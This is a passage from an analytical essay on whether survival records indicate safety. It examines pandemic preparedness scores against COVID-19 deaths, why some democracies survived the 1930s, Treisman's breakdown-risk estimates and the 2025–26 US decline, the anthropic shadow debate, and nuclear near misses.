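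The sources disagree most about countries with low preparedness scores, where IHME's estimates are typically two to three times those of the World Health Organization. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two sources rely too heavily on official counts. Postmortem studies in Africa give this some support, and one in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the authorities had reported. But for almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia, IHME's figures also come from a statistical model. If that model predicts more deaths wherever health systems are weak, it may itself create part of any link between preparedness and deaths.

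The adjustment for age might bias the result in the same direction. Ledesma and colleagues acknowledge that deaths outside rich countries may be less concentrated among the old. If so, using American rates would underestimate expected deaths in young, poor countries and make their mortality ratios look too high. Those countries tend to have low index scores.

Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two others worked at Brown University, which helped construct the index. They declared no competing interests, but they did report the tests that failed, which are the main reason to treat their conclusion cautiously. The study provides good evidence that high preparedness did not cause more deaths, but much weaker evidence that it prevented deaths.

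### Plans, effective government and trust

The index combines preparations for epidemics with broad features of a society, so Ledesma and colleagues could examine these separately. The table shows how strongly some of them were associated with the age-adjusted mortality ratio.

| Indicator | Correlation with the mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Socioeconomic resilience | −0.51 |
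| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Strength of laboratories | −0.14 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

Government effectiveness, meaning how well a government makes and carries out policy, was a much better predictor than any preparation specific to epidemics, and remained so after adjustment for income. It belongs to the index's broader category of social and political risks, which was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. The United States ranked first on the whole index but 30th among 57 high-income countries in this category, and 40 of those countries had a lower mortality ratio.

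Exercises may still help. After adjustment for income, a score five points higher for exercising response plans was associated with a ratio 0.11 lower. This was about half the effect of government effectiveness, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A questionnaire can more easily record that an exercise took place than whether anybody learned from it. Indicators of readiness for AI, such as emergency plans and stockpiles, may have the same weakness.

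A larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022), tested 12 measures of preparedness, including the 2019 index, in 177 countries. None was meaningfully associated with infection rates or the share of infections that were fatal up to September 2021. The analysis adjusted for factors such as age, income, altitude, season and body weight, as well as the number of bat species that carry related viruses, a rough guide to earlier exposure. IHME's summary of the study, *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), also lists democracy and hospital capacity among the factors without a significant link.

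This is a problem for Ledesma and colleagues' finding, because their study also used IHME's estimates. But the two analyses differ in several ways. Ledesma and colleagues counted all excess deaths, including those from disrupted hospital care, and adjusted for fewer factors. Some of the other analysis's extra adjustments might remove real benefits of preparedness, for example if richer countries did better because they could afford to prepare. Still, a result that depends on the choice of data and adjustments is a poor reason to trust a country's score.

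*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* found that infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other more, and where there was less corruption. If these links are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by 40%. Among countries with good access to vaccines, vaccination rates were also higher where people were more trusting. This makes a causal effect plausible, since governments need people's cooperation when they ask them to stay at home or accept a new vaccine.

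The evidence on trust also has gaps. Most of the variation in infection rates between countries remained unexplained. Ledesma and colleagues found that confidence in government was associated with fewer deaths after adjusting for income, but trust in medical advice was not. Vietnam is a popular example of the benefits of trust. Thomas Bollyky, one of the study's authors, said that Vietnam should have failed by the usual measures of preparedness and that its people's trust in government is among the highest in the world, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. However, Vietnam's preparedness index score of 49.1 was above the world average, and surveys of trust may be less reliable in a one-party state.

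Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the scores on different grounds, arguing that they are meant to identify gaps that a country can fill. They say laboratories and plans are necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders also have to use them and people have to cooperate. On this view, a low score is still a reason to worry even though a high score offers little reassurance. This is a sensible way to use an index, but it largely abandons the claim that measured capacity can replace a record of performance.

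Experience with SARS helped countries respond to COVID-19 more than most formal preparation did, probably because the diseases were alike. They had similar symptoms, and authorities could fight both with isolation, quarantine and contact tracing, although SARS spread mainly in hospitals and was much less contagious. Western countries had more recent experience with influenza and, in the words of Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, "saw the threat through the lens of influenza". That familiarity may have slowed their response to COVID-19.

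The experience that helped countries respond to COVID-19 came from epidemics that had harmed them. In 2019, a forecaster who ranked countries by fewest SARS deaths would have put Italy and the United States ahead of Taiwan and Singapore. Few deaths could mean that a country had good defences or that the virus had hardly reached it, and only good defences would be a reason for confidence about the next epidemic.

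## Democracies that survived the Great Depression, and democracies now

The Great Depression hit almost every democracy, whereas SARS hardly reached most countries. It was also far worse than the slumps most of those democracies had known. If a democracy's record helps predict how it will cope with a more severe shock, democracies with the longest records should have survived the 1930s more often than new ones.

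### Which democracies survived

Democracy fell in Italy in 1922, Poland in 1926, Germany in 1933 and Estonia in 1934, and all four countries had become democratic only around the end of the First World War. It survived the Depression in twelve countries with longer experience of competitive elections: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, conclude that the upheavals of the 1920s and 1930s destroyed only new and fragile democracies. Some of the weakest had already fallen before 1929, so the Depression did not test them.

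In *Democratic Stability in an Age of Crisis* (2020), Cornell, Møller and Skaaning name two things that protected democracies, which were time to become established and a strong "associational landscape" of well-organised parties, unions and other voluntary groups. Such groups can hold people's loyalty in a crisis and organise resistance to a coup. The Depression and the appeal of totalitarian movements did little damage to democracies that had both protections. According to Democracy Digest's *Democratic resilience*, the quality of democracy in these states rose during the 1930s. Associations did not always protect democracy, however. The Nazis recruited through Weimar Germany's many clubs.

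The few dozen interwar democracies are a small sample for a statistical study, so Cornell and colleagues added case studies of Denmark, the United Kingdom, France and Uruguay, where the elected president dissolved parliament in 1933. Case studies can show whether parties and associations helped protect democracy during the crisis or merely existed in the countries where it survived.

Old democracies were also mostly rich, and had mostly won the First World War or stayed out of it. Neither advantage explains the pattern well by itself. Italy was on the winning side and Argentina was neutral, yet both lost their democracies. Germany and Austria were richer per head than Finland and Czechoslovakia, whose equally new democracies survived the Depression. Still, with so few countries, one can nearly always find some other difference between the democracies that fell and those that survived.

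The survival of all twelve old democracies doesn't show that their risk of collapse was close to zero. If each had had a 22% chance of collapsing, independently of the others, there would still have been a 5% chance that all twelve survived. The contrast with the new democracies is still good evidence that the old ones were safer.

Five of the twelve soon lost their democracies anyway. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) lists Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the countries where invasion ended democracy at the start of the Second World War. Long experience of elections had helped these five cope with unemployment and extremist parties, but it could not protect them from German invasion.

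Cornell and colleagues use the interwar years to argue that the old democracies of Western Europe and North America are not fragile today. Yet Møller also says that today's challenges "differ fundamentally" from those of that period, as Democracy Digest's *Democratic renewal in an age of crisis* reports. He meant this as an answer to people who see another 1933 coming. But if the challenges are so different, both the survival of old democracies in the 1930s and the fall of Weimar are weaker evidence about whether old democracies will survive now.

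### Consolidated, or merely still standing

An old democracy may have survived because it is consolidated or because circumstances have been favourable. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) developed a way to separate the two cases. In standard survival models, every democracy eventually falls. Svolik instead assumes that a share π of democracies are consolidated and face practically no risk of reverting to authoritarian rule. The others have a probability S(t) of lasting t years.

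A democracy that falls cannot have been consolidated. One that is still standing after t years may be of either type, and the chance of finding it standing is

π + (1 − π) × S(t).

The method finds the share and the survival curve that best fit the dates at which democracies fell. If many fall in their early years and then the failures almost stop, the curve flattens, and the level at which it flattens is an estimate of π. Svolik also let both the share and the curve depend on a country's characteristics. Richer countries were more likely to have consolidated democracies, but among unconsolidated ones, only recessions, not income, affected when they fell.

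Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a democracy of a given age is consolidated:

π ÷ (π + (1 − π) × S(t)).

Suppose half of all democracies are consolidated from the start, and the others have either a 5% or a 1% chance of falling each year. The table shows how strongly a democracy's age indicates that it is consolidated in each case.

| Age of the democracy | Chance that it is consolidated, if others fall at 5% a year | Chance that it is consolidated, if others fall at 1% a year |
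|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 74% | 55% |
| 50 years | 93% | 62% |
| 100 years | 99% | 73% |

A democracy's age never proves that it is consolidated, and if unconsolidated democracies rarely fall, even a century of survival leaves considerable doubt. If recessions bring them down, surviving a long boom is only weak evidence of consolidation, and the number of recessions a democracy has survived is a better measure than its age.

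The model explains the decline in failures by dividing democracies into two types, but failures might also tail off because every democracy gradually becomes safer. A list of dates alone is hardly enough to distinguish these explanations, and selection among firms with unequal risks raised the same problem. Also, "consolidated" can only mean safe from the kinds of shock in the data.

### The income threshold

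Wealth is easier to observe than consolidation. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, in 1985 prices adjusted for purchasing power. That was Argentina's income in 1975, the year before a military coup. The 32 democracies above this threshold had spent a combined 736 years there without a collapse, while 39 of the 69 below it had fallen. According to The Common Reader's *How Democracies End*, Przeworski repeated the claim in a 2019 book, writing that in economically developed countries "democracies are impregnable".

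Przeworski and Limongi set the threshold at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, so no failure in their data could lie above it. The 736 years without a collapse are evidence of resilience, but they are compatible with a risk of collapse of up to about 0.4% a year, or 18% over 50 years. The data therefore don't justify calling these democracies "impregnable".

Later cases are a better test. Thailand was slightly richer than the threshold, by some estimates, when its army seized power in 2006. Mauritius is a clearer exception, because its income was considerably higher than the threshold, which is roughly $17,000 in 2023 prices. It was also one of Africa's longest-standing democracies. Yet *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mauritius slipped into autocracy in 2023, after its government had censored the media and harassed journalists. The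 report comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project in which thousands of experts rate countries' institutions.

Nord and colleagues place Mauritius in 2023 in a "grey zone" near the border between democracy and autocracy. The opposition won the 2024 election, and by 2025 the country counted as a democracy again. Mauritian democracy never fell if only coups and cancelled elections count as a fall. The threshold has held up very well against coups and cancelled elections, but less well against governments that keep holding elections while making it harder for the opposition to win.

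### Treisman's base rate

Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, made the best-developed case that rich, old democracies are safe. He objected that people who warn about American democracy rely on a few chosen analogies, such as Weimar Germany or Chile under Allende. He instead estimated the risk from all the available cases, as in reference-class forecasting.

In the 2021 draft, Treisman fitted survival models to several databases, including Polity, which scores countries from −10 to +10 and counts those with 6 or more as democracies. In the Polity data, doubling income per head was associated with a risk of breakdown about a third lower, and each extra percentage point of economic growth with a risk about 8% lower. The risk was also lower in democracies with longer experience and higher in countries where democracy had failed before. Income was no longer a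 significant predictor when he added inequality, state capacity, and oil and gas revenue, which can free rulers from depending on taxes. But he had these figures for fewer countries, and state capacity correlates so closely with income (0.86) that their effects are hard to separate.

Good Authority, a political science website, gives the resulting estimates for the United States. The yearly risk of breakdown reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century, rose a little during the Depression, and had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. No democracy has failed with an estimated risk that low. The risk was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup.

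The percentages make these comparisons less reassuring. If the American risk was below 1 in 3,000, the model's estimated risk of collapse was below 2.6% for German democracy in 1932 and below 7% for Chilean democracy in 1972. Germany's collapse is consistent with the model, since about one in 40 democracies with a 2.6% risk should fall each year, but the model could not have identified Weimar as a democracy on the point of collapse. It uses income, growth, political history and neighbours, and includes no information about who is about to become chancellor.

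The American figure also depends on extrapolation. The main Polity analysis covers 3,656 years of democratic government across all countries. If every country had been as safe as the United States was in 2016, one would expect only about one failure in all those years. Counting failures among rich, old democracies can't measure a risk that small, so the estimate relies on the trend seen in poorer and younger democracies continuing. Treisman acknowledged that forecasts of this kind hold only if past patterns do, and offered his as a benchmark.

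He did not claim that American democracy was in good health. According to Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he thought it was very unlikely to break down but could quite plausibly decline in quality.

### Leaders who weaken democracy gradually

The main objection to Treisman's argument is that democracies now tend to end differently. They used to end in military coups, which had a clear date. Now elected leaders more often keep holding elections while weakening the courts, the press and the legislature over several years. A database that records only whether a country still counts as a democracy may not reflect this decline until very late.

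Treisman's own classification of 195 breakdowns supports part of this. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups caused 44% of breakdowns and incumbent leaders caused 49%. In the data of Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since 1972, coups caused 23% and incumbents 76%. He attributes the change to a sharp fall in coups and finds no unusual rise in takeovers by incumbents. Wealth also seemed to protect against such takeovers, significantly so in two of the three databases he tested. The change in how democracies break down therefore weakens his argument but does not refute it.

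Gradual erosion may still have different causes from collapse. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied countries where elected leaders had weakened democracy, including the United States, and found that economic inequality helped predict erosion. Evidence linking inequality to the coups of earlier decades had been mixed, and Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown. If Rau and Stokes are right, high inequality can leave a country vulnerable even if it has the wealth and experience that protected democracies in the past.

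A country's own history may be a poor guide for a similar reason. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* names four threats that can each cause democratic backsliding: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and the growth of executive power. Americans had worried about their democracy in at least five earlier periods, but all four threats had never been present at once. Having survived some of the threats separately is only partial evidence that the country can survive all four together.

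Other researchers doubt that the decline is as large as the ratings suggest. Measures like V-Dem's rely on expert judgement, and *Global Challenges to Democracy*, a survey of the debate, notes that experts' standards may shift over time. If experts have become stricter or more worried, a country's score could fall even if little there had changed. In *The Danger is Real* (2022), Yascha Mounk replied to an optimistic article by Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao that resembled Treisman's, accusing them of trying to revive a consensus that had died for good reasons.

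### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has since provided a test. V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and limits on executive power. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st in a single year. The 2025 drop was the largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. A comparable decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India and Türkiye. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify the United States as a liberal democracy.

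Most of the damage was to limits on the president. The score for constraints by Congress fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, and the score for constraints by the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Scores for elections stayed stable, but V-Dem reassesses those only in election years, so the 2025 figures reflect the 2024 election.

Political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, also saw a sharp fall, from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a partial recovery to 60 in July 2026, about the same as the lowest point of Trump's first term. By that comparison, V-Dem's scores show a much larger decline, because its 2025 score is well below its first-term low of 0.73.

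The experts also disagreed about what kind of system the country had. In July, 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on power, and 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks. Only 1% thought that those in power could no longer be voted out, but on average the experts gave an 8% chance that this would be true in 2032. Treisman's estimated yearly risk of 1 in 3,000 would amount to only 0.2% over six years. Bright Line Watch notes that its experts have tended to be too pessimistic, but their forecast would have to be about 40 times too high to match Treisman's estimate.

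The midterm elections of November 2026 went better than many had feared. *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026) discusses Frances Lee's September prediction that the elections would follow the normal pattern. The president's party lost seats, as it usually does, and turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in over a century. Redrawn districts did not prevent Republican losses, and in North Carolina the new map seems to have lost them seats. Trump accepted the results, and losing candidates had generally conceded by 9 November, although some very close races were still undecided.

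An election can remove politicians from office without having been fair. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), which the international civil society alliance published the day before the midterms, described an unfair contest, with aggressive redistricting, error-prone citizenship checks, threats against election workers and armed agents questioning voters. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to October, rated one area of American democracy stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern. The midterms are good evidence that voters could still punish the governing party, but much weaker evidence that Congress and the courts had regained the powers they lost in 2025.

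Treisman has therefore been right so far about breakdown, and he was also right to warn that quality might decline. But two years without a breakdown add little support for his very low estimate. If the true risk in 2025 and 2026 had been 5% a year, democracy would still have had a 90% chance of surviving both years. Someone who had thought a risk of 5% and a risk of 1 in 3,000 equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of only about 53%.

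Democratic decline is also linked to a higher risk of breakdown. In Treisman's analysis of the V-Dem data, a democracy that scored 0.1 lower on the electoral index had nearly four times the risk of breakdown, other things being equal. A country that loses some of its checks on power without collapsing may be recorded as a success while becoming less likely to survive the next crisis.

As with the banks, the size of the loss in an earlier crisis was a warning sign. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and never fully recovered. Someone who knew only that democracy had survived those four years would have been reassured in 2024. But this is a single case, and the same president was in office during both declines, so the second may reflect him as much as the institutions meant to restrain him.

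## Extinction risks and nuclear war, where only survivors can read the record

When a democracy falls, its citizens and neighbours usually live to record it, so Treisman could count breakdowns as well as survivals. Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so people can only ever look back on a history without it. Some researchers therefore doubt that this history is evidence of safety. Others have raised the same doubt about the decades since 1945, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war.

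### Missing failures and missing observers

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates ordinary survivorship bias with David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None had a fatal heart attack before turning 100, but David would probably have found such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. He could correct the error by looking for people on the same diet who died young. Researchers who study firms can do much the same, because bankrupt firms leave behind creditors and court files.

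No search of the archives can correct for anthropic selection, because if the failure had happened there would be nobody to search them. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, proposed a simple model of how this might mislead people. A catastrophe has a probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. By Bayes' rule, people who exist afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past with probability

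PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

This is lower than P, because some of the histories that include the catastrophe have no people after it. Dividing P by this probability gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q.

The paper's example is an eruption like that of Toba, an Indonesian volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago and, on one speculative account, left only about 1,000 people alive. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. People are left on 550 planets, and 50 of these, or 9.1%, have had an eruption. The parameter is 50% ÷ 9.1%, or 5.5.

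The figure of 5.5 is the chance of an eruption on any planet divided by the share of surviving planets that have had one. Ćirković interpreted this as the factor by which survivors underestimate the risk, but nobody in the model estimates risk from a record. People on each surviving planet find either one eruption or none, and what they should conclude from that is a separate question.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named the supposed bias in *Anthropic Shadow*. The shadow covers catastrophes so large or so recent that nobody could be here to find their traces, such as the impact of an asteroid 100 kilometres wide in the last million years. They argue that it affects estimates based mainly on Earth's own history, such as those for asteroids and supervolcanoes. It matters little for a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can estimate that risk by studying the stars around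 the Sun. Their measure of the bias increases as the chance of surviving the event falls, and grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. They concluded that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Their main example of such an event is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in which space falls into a lower energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not trigger it, because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon with far more energy for about 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this long survival is not evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if vacuum decay had occurred.

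Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. For disasters that destroy one planet at a time, they pointed out that Mercury through Neptune all still exist. For vacuum decay, they used the date of Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region of space was destroyed. Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes struck a given region every 1.1 billion years on average, only about one observer in 1,000 would live on a planet that formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that these events happen at most about once in a billion years. They noted that this limit does not apply to nuclear war, which only became possible with new technology.

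### Why survival can still be evidence of safety

Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. In the main example, Jack lives on an Earth where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation. Jack knows how deadly such eruptions are and can count the past ones, none of which killed everyone. Thomas says that if the record is long enough, Jack should expect eruptions to be about as frequent as they have been so far.

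Ćirković's numbers illustrate why. Suppose that Jack sees one eruption in the past 11 periods, and that any eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

| | Eruption has a 50% chance per period | Eruption has a 1 in 11 chance per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
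| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Jack's evidence favours a 1 in 11 chance of eruption over a 50% chance by about 72 to 1, exactly as if he had flipped a coin 11 times and got one head. Among worlds that survive, one eruption in 11 periods is more likely if the true chance is 50%, or 5.5 times the observed rate, than if it is 1 in 11. But a world with such frequent and deadly eruptions would almost certainly have ended by now, so the survival of Jack's world is much stronger evidence for the lower chance. Thomas calls it a form of base-rate neglect to compare only the surviving worlds and conclude that Jack's record badly understates the danger.

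The intuition behind the shadow is similar to a familiar example about fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so the lack of small fish in her catch is no evidence of how many are in the pond. Thomas adds that if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is itself evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone does not settle what she should believe. In Jack's case, the survival of somebody to look at the record is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

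Thomas then argues that it makes no difference that Jack's own life depended on the outcome. Suppose Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. His dog has a known chance of barking at each head, but never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence about the coin, because the probability of silence depends only on the number of heads. Jill is a Martian who studies eruptions on Earth and would have existed whatever happened there. She should treat fatal eruptions the way Jacob treats barks. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt.

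Thomas expects the step from Jacob to Jill to be controversial. Eruptions, presumably unlike Jacob's coin, affect how many people ever live, and some theories of anthropic reasoning treat that difference as relevant. The step from Jill to Jack seems harder to reject. If a Martian and an Earthling had the same geological data but made different forecasts for the same volcano, at least one of them would need an unusual reason.

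The argument also applies to humanity's survival so far. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, which supports a yearly risk of natural extinction of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who made this estimate in 2019, worried that it might be biased, because a species may need a very long time before it can study its own past. Any species that does so would then find a long history of survival. Thomas replies that a species is much more likely to reach this stage if the risk is low, and that including this evidence restores the original estimate. The same correction makes Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method unnecessary. At the 95% level, their method shows that the average time between vacuum decays is at least 2.5 billion years, while survival since the Big Bang alone gives at least 4.5 billion.

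Crisford had earlier made much the same case in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an imaginary planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But once they have counted the catastrophes, they can learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky.

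Crisford also imagines a game of Russian roulette with one of two guns, picked at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first shot and has to play again might reason that survivors always observe survival, conclude that the first shot revealed nothing, and switch guns. A player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for one who keeps the same gun.

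In a forum thread that Rose (2024) opened under the title of Thomas's paper, Will Howard objected that selection should still affect decisions. In Howard's game, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Everyone who survives to make a choice has therefore drawn no red balls, whatever was in the jar. But these players are more likely to have safe jars, just as institutions that survive several shocks are more likely to be robust. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave the best strategy.

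Another commenter, Trammell, offered an even simpler example. The risk of extinction is either 50% in each period or zero, with even odds. In that case, surviving the first period lowers the probability of the 50% risk from one half to one third:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

Someone who moves to a place where it rains either on half of all days or never, without knowing which, should make the same revision after a dry first day, even though rain would not have killed them.

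### When a shadow would return

Lukas Finnveden replied in the same thread that Trammell's example relies on there being only one planet. His reply concerns the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their world. This makes worlds with few observers more probable, because a randomly picked observer is more likely to occupy any particular place in a short history than in a long one. The reasoning leads to the prediction that humanity will probably end relatively soon, which philosophers call the Doomsday argument.

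With one planet and two periods, people who reach the second period know how many observers there are, so the assumption makes no further difference. With two planets, they do not know whether the other planet survived. In Trammell's example, the probability that the risk is 50% is then about 37% instead of 33%. Finnveden thought that adding planets would never make the difference very large. Trammell answered that this was not really an anthropic shadow, because survival still lowers the probability a great deal, from 62.5% to 37%. The remaining difference is part of the Doomsday argument, and Finnveden accepted this.

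Crisford could restore the original shadow only by assuming that a very large number of planets are inhabited and that people regard themselves as a random sample only of observers at the same point in their own planet's history. Somebody somewhere would then reach that point whatever the risk, so survival would not be evidence about that risk, and the probability in Trammell's example would stay at one half. "The same point" is hard to define for an alien species, and Ćirković and colleagues do not argue for this choice. The self-sampling assumption's main rival, which gives extra weight to worlds with more observers, does not produce a shadow either.

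Some researchers still accept the anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so surprisingly small human actions could trigger it. But Turchin estimates that in most plausible cases the bias shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves at least millions of years.

Both sides agree that a record of zero extinctions does not show that the risk is zero. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, its chance of heads is probably small, but an estimate of exactly zero is probably too low. The two sides disagree about whether a longer record without extinction should make people more confident that the risk is low. Thomas's argument that it should is stronger, because the opposing view requires an odd choice of whom to count as a fellow observer and leads Russian roulette players to swap a gun that has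 just failed to kill them for one that probably will.

### Nuclear war since 1945

The world went 81 years without a nuclear war between August 1945 and August 2026. This record is compatible with a fairly high risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.6% every year, the world would still have had a 5% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1.2% chance of a nuclear war in the next year and a 55% chance of one in the next hundred. These figures are based only on the number of years without a nuclear war, so they ignore, for example, that only one country had nuclear weapons at the start.

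Anthropic selection has little effect on this record because many nuclear wars would leave billions of people alive. Suppose a nuclear war since 1945 had a 50% chance of happening, and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving one. Ćirković's parameter would be (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. Even if humanity had only a 50% chance of surviving, the parameter would be 1.5. In the first case, 47% of surviving worlds would have a nuclear war in their past, so people who find none have learned something, because they could easily have found one.

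Reed, in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, takes the opposite view, by analogy with a debate about design. Some people argue that the universe suits life so well that God must have designed it. A common reply is that if there are many universes, some will suit life by chance. Reed argues that this reply, if it works, also undermines inferring from the absence of nuclear catastrophe that the past risk was low, because some of the many worlds will escape even when the risk is high.

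Crisford's two guns suggest an answer. If thousands of people play, a few will survive with the dangerous gun, but any given survivor is still much more likely to have the safe one. Reed's argument also relies on nuclear close calls. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a version of the argument posted online, contends that conventional explanations don't adequately explain survival, given those close calls. This part of the argument does not need many worlds, because people can study close calls like any other accidents.

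### What near misses reveal

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes many near misses, in which accidents or errors raised the risk of a nuclear explosion but did not cause one. Because American missiles are kept on alert for rapid launch, leaders would have only a few minutes to recognise a false alarm.

In 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites an account in which one bomb parachuted into a tree. The other stayed in the aircraft until impact and ended up under almost 20 feet of mud. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, told Pentagon officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

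Goldsboro is evidence of both danger and safeguards, because a bomb came close to exploding but did not. The same is true of a long list of near misses. Suppose there had been 5, 20 or 100 incidents in 80 years that could have started a nuclear war, and that Laplace's rule gives the chance that the next incident will start one.

| Near misses in 80 years | Near misses per year | Chance that the next one leads to war | Yearly risk of war |
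|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 1 in 7 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 in 22 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1 in 102 | 1.2% |

A longer list of near misses hardly changes the estimated yearly risk of nuclear war for someone who knows nothing else about the safeguards, because each added incident is both another chance for war and another occasion when something prevented it. This calculation treats the incidents as similar and independent tests, which real incidents are not.

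*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online article, is more alarming. It concludes that nuclear war was very probable and that the world avoided it by luck. It assumes that there were many more close calls than the public knows about, and it applies a ratio from other fields of about 100 close calls to each actual event. However, if each close call had a 1% chance of starting a war, the world would have a 37% chance of avoiding war through 100 of them and about a 5% chance through 300. The conclusion therefore depends on how many serious incidents there were and on whether a ratio from other fields applies to nuclear weapons.

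The details of an incident can be more informative than the number of incidents. Investigators can find out how many safeguards failed and whether the last one worked by design or by luck. Engineers can also use the findings to improve safety. American nuclear weapons had no rigorous protection against fires and plane crashes before the mid-1970s, and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked to correct this after several accidents. If they succeeded, today's weapons are safer than the early accidents suggest, at least in a plane crash.

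But people often draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, while ratings after a failure differed significantly. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

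Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A Bayesian might defend their riskier choices because getting through a near miss is some evidence that the safeguards work, but this finding suggests the choices did not simply reflect a better estimate of the odds. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied the effect with known hazards such as hurricanes in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Schneier (2015) reports in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to underestimate the danger and take more risks.

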